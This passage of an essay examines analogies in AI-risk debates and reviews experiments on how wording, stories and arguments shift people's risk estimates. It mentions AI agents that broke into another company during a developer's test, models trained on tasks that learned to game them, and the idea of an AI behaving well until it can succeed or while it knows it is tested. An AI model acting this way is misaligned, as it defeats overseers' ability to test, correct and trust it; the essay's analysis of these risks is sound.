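These cases provide little evidence about whether people could control a very capable AI. Electricity kills people, but the current doesn't look for a way round a fuse. Narayanan and Kapoor don't really claim otherwise. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, and that a reader can accept one set without the other. Their case for safety is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

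Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage that distinguishes capability from power as part of that case. A very capable AI may still have little power over the world if people don't give it any. This usefully corrects arguments that go straight from intelligence to dominance, and it resembles the lesson of the chess games in which the engine started without its queen. However, the argument doesn't rely on the comparison with electricity, and it depends on companies continuing to withhold power when they could make money by handing it over.

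*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether even the Industrial Revolution is a large enough precedent for AI. When machines replaced physical labour, people moved to mental work, and it isn't clear where they would move if machines replaced that too. Narayanan's answer is that most work will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Supervision requires people who can recognise bad work, and Cotra said in 2023 that developers were already struggling to find contractors who could judge the code that models wrote.

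Readers can also learn less about catastrophe from the essay than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. MacAskill, whose range for existential risk is 1–10%, could agree with them about the median. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below one half already thinks it will probably not happen, and learning that the median outcome resembles electrification shouldn't change their estimate much.

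### How the prediction has fared

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that events were supporting their view. They say diffusion depends on how much people use an AI capability and for what, so it doesn't happen overnight even though companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people that quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

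They also criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They said the chart stops too early, because a year later the total was apparently only 200 million. But their own comparison also stops early, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, the month they published the guide.

On social effects, they pointed out that most observers were surprised when chatbots flattered people into delusions, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected hadn't materialised. These examples support their advice to prepare for surprises, but don't favour a reassuring forecast over an alarming one, since surprises can be worse than expected.

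The thesis of "AI as Normal Technology" is rather hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical, because they expect slow effects however fast the technology improves. News about capabilities would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, making it weak evidence either way. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, praises the phrase "normal technology" because it can cover AI that is disruptive and perhaps transformative. That breadth lets people who disagree use the same phrase, but it also means the phrase doesn't predict much.

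Narayanan and Kapoor did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions could fail, but they need careful judging. Experiments on persuasion, for example, usually measure changes of opinion or donations to charity, neither of which clearly goes against a person's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems learned to improve themselves, and that if it was wrong, it would probably be completely wrong.

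In February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported on a paper that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This lag supports the prediction of slow adoption, since a business can't hand its accounts to an agent that only usually gets them right. It is much less reassuring about control, because controlling agents also requires them to behave predictably.

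In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. But she objects that they infer continuity with past technologies from gradual effects, and then infer from continuity that AI is normal, when something quite new could also arrive gradually. She is right that speed is a poor test of what kind of thing AI is. Farming, for example, spread over thousands of years and changed human life more than most inventions have.

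The Hugging Face attack is a more direct problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They write in their guide that AI's risks come from deployment, not development, which gives society time to respond. But those agents broke into another company during a developer's own test, so no customer had to adopt anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security measures ended the attack within days. But if a test counts as deployment, the slow stages in the table don't protect against attacks like this one.

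### Making jet aircraft safe

In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that worrying about how to control superhuman AI was like worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that would cross oceans at close to the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jets safe before the jet engine existed. Engineers did it later through decades of careful, gradual refinement, and there was no single secret to it.

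This comparison gives a clearer account than the electricity one of how a technology became safe. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the seabed, put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it until it split. They found that the metal had cracked from fatigue at the corners of openings in the cabin, and later designers avoided the fault.

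The usual objection is that this method requires people to survive the failures. However bad a crash is, there are still investigators, factories and passengers afterwards, whereas an AI that took control of the world would leave nobody in a position to produce an improved version. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose developers have to learn from 20 serious failures before their systems are safe, and each failure has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of at least one unrecoverable failure is

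$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

For aircraft, the equivalent of the 1% was zero, so engineers could afford as many failures as it took.

LeCun's defenders can say that AI failures vary in size, and that developers will learn from small ones how to prevent large ones. This is already happening to some extent, since investigators worked through the messages of the Hugging Face agents much as others had worked through the wreckage of the Comets. This kind of learning works best when large failures have the same causes as small ones. Metal fatigue can cause both, and it develops in the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting the aircraft. A capable AI might behave well until it had a real chance of success, in which case developers would have learned little about the large failure from the small ones.

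LeCun's choice of aircraft also helps his argument. Engineers worked hard on hydrogen airships too, but passengers gave up on them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Comparing AI to airships would suggest that some designs never become safe enough and that people should abandon them. AI is more like a jet than an airship only if engineers can find and fix its faults, which is what LeCun set out to show.

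### Bringing up a child or a cub

Developers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour directly, so some people compare the process to bringing up a child. Children who grow up with kindness and good examples usually become decent adults, so developers might get decent AI by treating it well and showing it how to behave.

But a child starts with a human brain. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, treating the two as similarly as they could. After nine months Gua had learned to use a spoon but not to say any words. Upbringing works on the abilities and inclinations a learner already has. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it may begin its later training with something like human values to build on, or it may only have learned to describe those values.

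On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra made this point by comparing training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but as an adult it can still tear its owner's face off, however carefully the owner raised it. She mentioned chimpanzees that had lived in people's homes for years before attacking somebody. She expects AI systems to share most human concepts, just as a chimpanzee knows what an object is, but worries that they will have impulses that people don't share or understand.

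Hinton made a similar comparison in 2025, saying that people were like the owner of a very cute tiger cub and ought to worry unless they could be sure it wouldn't want to kill them when it grew up. This is a reasonable warning against judging a system by how it behaves while it is weak. Tiger cubs and puppies are both playful, so for an owner who couldn't tell them apart, playfulness would be almost no evidence that the animal was a puppy or that it was a tiger.

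A few months later Hinton proposed a solution: giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said that a mother and her baby were the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This reverses the roles, making humans the young. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically.

The example of a mother and her baby gives some support to the idea that a more capable being can care reliably about a weaker one. But natural selection produced that care over millions of years, by favouring mothers whose young survived, and some mothers still neglect their babies. The word "control" also overstates a baby's influence, since a baby can get its mother to feed it or pick it up but can't stop her from moving house or giving it medicine. People who want to keep deciding their own future might not be satisfied with an AI that loved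 them in this way.

### Choosing the animal

Barnett asked why Cotra's example was a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Both are mammals that people raise from infancy, and neither was designed line by line, so Cotra's objection to the Google Maps comparison doesn't favour one over the other. The chimpanzee makes good behaviour in training look like a temporary phase, while the retriever makes it look like a sign of good character. The speaker's choice of animal therefore changes the listener's conclusion without teaching them anything about AI.

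The animals also differ in strength. A hamster wouldn't frighten anyone, even if it were hostile. Someone who compares AI to a tiger is therefore making two claims, that AI will become powerful and that it will be hostile. Evidence for the first can make the second seem better supported than it is.

A retriever differs from a chimpanzee because of its ancestry. Breeders chose which dogs would have puppies, partly by how they behaved towards people, whereas nobody had bred the ancestors of the pet chimpanzees. Starting in 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev tested the effect of breeding on silver foxes in Siberia. He bred from the tamest animals in each generation and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would come from their genes and not from handling. Within about ten generations, some of the foxes wagged their tails and sought out human company. They had little of the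 upbringing that Gua had, but unlike her they had been bred for tameness.

AI training resembles the fox experiment in one important way: it changes underlying dispositions as well as outward behaviour. Developers reward a model for how it behaves towards people, and each reward changes the parameters that produce that behaviour. A chimpanzee's violence comes from millions of years of life in the forest, but a language model has no wild ancestors, so anyone who compares AI to a chimpanzee has to explain where an AI's equivalent of that violence would come from.

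A plausible answer is that developers are breeding for more than one trait. They reward models for being pleasant to users, and also for solving problems and completing tasks. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the second kind of training made all four pairs of models game their tasks more often. A breeder who selected dogs both for gentleness and for winning fights couldn't predict the puppies' temperament from either aim alone.

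The retriever would be the better comparison if training changed what a system pursued, so that it behaved well even in unfamiliar situations where it could gain by behaving badly and believed that nobody would find out. The chimpanzee would be better if other aims survived training and appeared when the situation changed. Cotra called analogies "leaky" and said that the field badly needed tests that could tell such possibilities apart. She warned that training a model out of some bad behaviour and then showing that it behaved well on new examples wouldn't be enough. Belyaev could trust a fox that came up to him wagging its tail because the fox didn't know he was choosing which foxes to breed, whereas a language model may know that it is being tested and what its testers hope to see.

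## Experiments on whether wording and stories change judgements of risk

How dangerous listeners think AI is shouldn't depend on whether a speaker compares it to a chimpanzee or a golden retriever, and experiments can test whether it does. Psychologists have studied similar questions since the 1970s, mostly using examples about wars, crime and elections, and researchers have recently begun to test descriptions of AI. These recent studies measure attitudes to AI, support for policies, and stated probabilities, and a text may change one of these without changing the others.

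### Resemblances that should be irrelevant

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. He wrote two versions with the same basic facts. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which might remind a reader of the Second World War. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response, although they didn't rate the crisis as any more like the Second World War than the other students did.

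The name of a building has no causal connection with whether an intervention will succeed, so it is not a relevant similarity by Hesse's test. Gilovich's students knew only what he told them about the crisis, so even a small hint could influence their judgement. People hearing about superintelligent AI for the first time are in a similar position. Someone who has followed the subject for years has other reasons for their opinion, so a passing resemblance would probably affect them less.

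Gilovich measured students' recommendations, not their estimates of probability. A student might favour sending troops because the comparison with the Second World War made intervention seem honourable, without thinking it any more likely to work.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky described rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half of the readers saw crime described as a beast, and the other half as a virus. Both groups saw the same statistics and then suggested what the city should do.

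The first experiment, with 485 students, used several phrases for each metaphor, such as crime "preying on" or "infecting" the city. The second, with 347 people recruited online, changed only one word. About 71% of those who read "beast" proposed catching and punishing criminals, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. This difference was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, people usually pointed to the statistics.

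Three further experiments looked at how the metaphor worked. In the first, 312 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The two groups' suggestions didn't differ, so thinking about the word beforehand was not enough to change them. In the second, 185 people read a report with a metaphor in the first sentence, and they chose to look up information that fitted it. In the third, 190 other people read the metaphor in the last sentence and showed no such preference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows. That is plausible, but with samples of this size an effect can easily appear in one experiment and not in the next.

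In the original design, everybody read one metaphor or the other, so there was no neutral version for comparison. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that called crime just "a problem". They also noticed that the rest of the report contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus. They tested the report with and without these phrases, and in two of their four experiments they also asked about people's preferences before they read the report.

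Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they saw. The first three experiments had roughly 250 participants each, which gave them about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough, and again found no effect.

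The original team ran the successful replications. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor still influenced people when they chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. After Steen's study, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reported that public opinion on crime had shifted but that the metaphors still influenced people. The researchers argued that such experiments need up-to-date measures of what people already think.

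The wider research suggests that metaphors are, on average, slightly more persuasive than literal wording. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, cite several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, that found this average effect. The results varied a lot, and some metaphors made a text less persuasive. In their first experiment, 331 people read an opinion article arguing for a United Nations intervention in which a region would be "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war. Readers of the fresher metaphors rated the article's quality at 5.63 out of 7, against 5.28 for the literal version, and people who thought better of the article were more favourable to its policy. In two experiments with a shorter article, metaphors didn't persuade people through the article's perceived quality, but they did through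 how novel and enjoyable people found the text.

The gap of 17 percentage points from one word is therefore a poor estimate of a typical metaphor's effect. A comparison such as the second species argument may have a larger effect because it runs for several sentences and includes reasons, but those reasons make it hard to tell whether the metaphor itself persuaded people.

### Detailed stories and imagined outcomes

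Stories about AI catastrophe raise a different problem, because adding details to a story makes it less probable but can make it more convincing. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

since every case in which both happen is also a case in which $B$ happens. People who judge the combination to be more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented in 1983. In their most famous example, they described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

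Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among forecasters. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, they asked 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. One group was asked about the United States and the Soviet Union completely suspending diplomatic relations. The other was asked about the Soviet Union invading Poland *and* the two countries completely suspending relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

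The second group's event was part of the first group's, so the averages can't both be right, but this doesn't show which was wrong. The first group may have given a low figure because nobody had suggested a reason for breaking off relations, such as an invasion of Poland. A detailed story about AI can similarly help by pointing out a route to disaster that a person had overlooked, and it is then reasonable for them to raise their estimate of disaster in general. But it is a mistake to judge that particular story more likely than disaster by any route.

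Suppose someone reads a story in which an AI escapes from its developer, recruits human helpers and then releases an engineered virus. If, to use invented figures, the first step has a 20% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third a 10% chance if the first two happen, the whole story has a probability of 1%. A reader who finds each step believable could easily come away with a much higher figure. Readers could also overestimate the probability of a detailed, reassuring story in which companies adopt AI slowly, regulators respond in time and engineers fix each fault, because it too requires several things to go right.

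Rewording the question can make the mistake less common. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When people were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. This is harder to apply to AI because we can't observe 100 futures, but a person can still ask how many of 100 imagined futures containing a catastrophe would follow the story they have just read.

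Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner had a better chance than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll attributed this to people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

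This explanation predicts that an outcome will seem less likely if people struggle to imagine it. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in 1985 by asking some students to imagine catching an invented disease and others only to read about it. For some students the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, and for others they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined it thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture. People who try and fail to picture how an AI would defeat humanity may therefore underestimate the risk, and a gripping story about AI could lead people to overestimate it.

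### Describing AI in human terms

Critics often object to describing AI with words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates", because they make software seem like a person and mislead the public about its dangers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes people's opinions.

The researchers took excerpts from published articles and wrote two versions with the same content. For example, the human-like version reads that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other reads that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half the articles were about language models and half were about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on services such as Netflix. Participants in four groups each read one packet of seven or eight pages, in one version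 and about one technology, and answered questions before and after. A fifth group read three unedited articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 Americans, including 97 in the warning group.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. The researchers calculated 13 outcomes from the answers and a Bayes factor for each. Here, a Bayes factor is the ratio of how likely the results are if the text changed people's views to how likely they are if it didn't. It does not measure whether those views are correct.

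| Comparison | Outcomes with evidence of an effect | Outcomes with evidence of little or no effect | Inconclusive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like wording, both technologies together | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Human-like wording, language models only | 1 (weak) | 7 | 5 |
| Human-like wording, recommendation systems only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Catastrophe warnings, before and after | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The one weak effect concerned whether AI would become as good as human teachers. Human-like wording therefore had little or no immediate effect on most outcomes, including fear of losing control when the two technologies were combined. The effect could still be too small for a sample of this size to detect, or could build up over years of reading about machines that think. Most participants may also have met such language so often that one more article made no difference.

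In a separate writing task, people described a picture of somebody talking to a chatbot. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the warning group used more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7. Elsewhere they describe a slightly higher Bayes factor as weak evidence, and "weak" seems the better description of both.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, and by its beliefs and intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40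 mental capacities, such as doing calculations and feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The video increased ratings of emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15 and of cognitive ones from 4.47 to 5.00, but barely changed ratings of bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers seem to have inferred more than the video told them. The machine and tool videos did not have this effect compared with no video. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, found the same pattern.

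The two sets of results may be compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the content fixed, whereas the companion video made a claim about the models themselves, that they could be social partners with intentions of their own, and some viewers apparently believed it. The researchers also measured different things. Somebody might decide that a chatbot has slightly more of a mind without becoming more worried that people will lose control of it. They might even trust it less as a source, since people who saw the companion video trusted a model's answers less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

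Grammar may matter more to people who know little about AI. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. One version made the chatbot the subject of the sentences, so that it "made an error when it recommended" a cure. In the other, the chatbot was "designed to provide" advice, and the cure "was generated". On average, the two groups rated the chatbot's responsibility almost equally, at 50 and 49 out of 100. But students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more when it was the subject.

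This result needs to be replicated. The researchers excluded 35 of their 157 participants, the difference was barely statistically significant, and most of the students had very little experience of AI. The two versions also differed in content as well as grammar, since only one called the advice an error. The researchers conclude that making the chatbot the subject shifted blame away from the company, but this depends on a statistical model that adjusts for experience. In the unadjusted averages, students blamed the company slightly more when the chatbot was the subject (72 against 69).

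### Warnings, fear and support for policy

People who read Hou's three warning articles changed their views more clearly. They rated AI's effect on society less favourably (Bayes factor about 147,000) and were less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). Their views about who is responsible for harm done by AI users or developers, and about AI replacing workers overall, changed little or not at all. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the outcome closest to the arguments about takeover.

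The warning result comes from comparing the same people's answers before and after reading, without a similar group who read something else. This design is weaker than the one Hou and colleagues used for human-like wording, since people may change their answers just because they were asked twice. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed between the two rounds, to avoid repetition, so part of any change could come from the questions. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, which makes that result more convincing.

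One of the warning articles claimed that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The experiment can't show whether this comparison affected anyone, because the articles also contained a lot of other alarming material.

In a study of fear and hope, an Oxford master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining how powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read none of them.

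The frightening article increased people's sense of risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The share who gave the risk the highest possible rating rose from 2% in the control group to 9% among readers of the frightening article, and the share who gave it the lowest rating fell by about two-thirds. The groups differed in the same way when the student asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five or ten years.

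Support for policy followed a different pattern. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and none did so clearly better than the others. Believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than being afraid. People who had read the frightening article were the most supportive of a six-month pause in some AI development. Because support for regulation also depends on whether people think it would help, it is a poor guide to how likely they think catastrophe is.

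The articles in this experiment differed in content as well as emotion, since the hopeful one had to describe what people were doing about the problem. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so some of the findings are probably due to chance. Still, the comparison with a control group supports the conclusion that a single article can raise people's sense of risk, at least for a few minutes.

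Concern also depends on whom a story is about. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased their concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories about large numbers of people. Extinction has no single victim, so this evidence suggests that people may feel less concern about it than about a smaller harm to an identifiable person. Concern differs from judged likelihood, since a person can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

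Advocacy groups test messages too. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three survey experiments conducted in 2022 and 2023 with 7,867 American adults. Most participants read a short message about AI and bias, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had also tried out metaphors in interviews, including AI as an amplifier that turns up the bias in its data and AI as a rigged game. The institute says its purpose is to help advocates move public discussion away from corporate interests and "inevitable harms". That purpose affects which messages it chose to test and what it counted as success, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

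The surveys are large and randomised, but people who read a message about biased data learned something that the control group didn't, so a difference between the groups may come from the information rather than the framing. A control group that read the same facts in plain language would have separated the two effects. Steen and colleagues used this kind of control when they described crime as "a problem". None of the surveys' messages concerned catastrophe, so they provide no direct evidence about how analogies affect estimates of existential risk.

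### How far stated probabilities move

The closest thing to a test of the main AI risk arguments is an informal poll, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Around 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each person then read one of eleven short texts and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were real arguments, including the second species argument. The eleventh, a control, was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but only said that AI could contribute a lot to music.

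In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their answer and 15% lowered it. The real arguments increased the average probability by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. People rated the argument about music as the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the three that raised probabilities least. They may have been rating how well written or agreeable each text was. Some answers probably changed only because people failed to give the same number twice. People who used a slider, which is hard to return to the same point, changed their answers in both directions much more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button.

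The arguments that raised probabilities most were about people misusing AI's power, AI helping to create dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast to control. The second species argument and the argument about competent agents with the wrong goals were in the next group. This ordering is weak evidence, because 500 people were divided among eleven texts, or only about 45 for each. If a third of them changed their answers, each argument's result depended on about 15 people.

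Appealing to expert opinion worked worst. One reader pointed out that the text making this appeal gave a low figure, such as 5%, as an example of what experts believe. Someone who started at 24% might reasonably lower their estimate after reading that, or might move towards the figure without much thought.

Adding counterarguments had a much larger effect than changing the argument. When each argument came with a short list of objections, 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 gave the same answer. In AI Impacts' rounds without objections, probabilities rose overall. Only 40 people saw the objections, but the result suggests that how people respond to an analogy may depend a lot on whether they hear a disanalogy straight afterwards.

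Larger increases followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

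The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
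|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what we would expect if people were learning from the arguments, because those who had already heard them had nothing new to take into account. We would also expect it if an hour with a confident speaker influenced beginners more than experts, whatever the speaker said. Having an equally good speaker argue the other side to a similar audience would help to separate these explanations.

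Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change. They compared the chance of 29 rises and 6 falls if rises had the frequency actually observed with the chance if rises and falls were equally likely:

$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}700$$

The figure is strong evidence that the answers tended to rise, but it doesn't show why they rose, let alone whether AI is dangerous. There was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Forty of the earlier answers couldn't be matched with later ones, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the real change was smaller than the measured one. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and he has a public position to defend, although the paper reports the results in enough detail for readers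 to see most of these limits.

The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already far above those that AI researchers usually give. In the same hour, people's confidence in their answers rose from 2.7 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Support for action was already so high that the event could hardly have raised it much, even if it greatly changed people's probability estimates.

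### Changing only the analogy

No published experiment seems to have varied only the analogy in an argument about AI catastrophe and measured the effect on people's probability estimates. The AI Impacts poll comes closest, but its arguments differ in their premises as well as their analogies. The student who compared fear with hope suggested testing analogies against technical explanations and sample scenarios, which would be a step toward such an experiment.

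Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Everyone could read the same explanation of how training might produce a system that behaves well while it is weak and badly once it is strong. The first group's version would compare the system to a pet chimpanzee, the second's would compare it to a golden retriever, and the third's would mention no animal. This would be Hofstadter's test of turning one knob at a time, done with hundreds of people instead of in one person's head. Any difference between the first two groups would be due to the choice of animal. Comparing them with the third would show whether the chimpanzee had raised estimates of the risk or the retriever had lowered them.

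It would need a lot of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ percentage points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. If $\sigma$ is 25 points, which is an assumption but a plausible one for answers spread between 0 and 100%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a difference of 1.3 points, the average change in the AI Impacts poll, would take almost 6,000. Asking for a probability beforehand would reduce these numbers, but people might then stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

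People in the group without an animal would still bring their own comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the American public, including a library, a child, a friend and a genie. An experimenter could ask participants for their own metaphors first, then see whether the chimpanzee comparison has less effect on those who already think of AI as a genie.

A difference between the groups would show that the analogy had persuaded people, but not which group's estimate was closer to the truth. A second stage could give each group the other's animal analogy and ask again. If the groups then gave similar answers, the main danger would be hearing only one analogy. If they still disagreed, the first analogy would have continued to influence people after they had heard the alternative, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky's account of early metaphors predicts.

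## How analogies enter probability estimates

Most people in those experiments gave a probability after a few minutes of reading or an hour of listening. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 22 people eight weeks to work out together why they disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe, a method researchers call adversarial collaboration. Half of them thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, and half were worried about one.

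### Two groups with different starting points

The sceptical group contained nine superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

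They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
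| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups expected AI to have similar abilities but very different consequences this century. Eight weeks of discussion hardly changed that. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because of news from outside the project, rather than a sceptic's argument: policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

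Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In an earlier and longer FRI tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, also didn't materially change either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Scholars in other fields can also be hard to persuade. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

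Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to what each group treated as normal. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the second species argument, which holds that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. FRI also used this comparison in its questionnaire, asking when AI's power over humans would match the power that humans held over other species in 2023.

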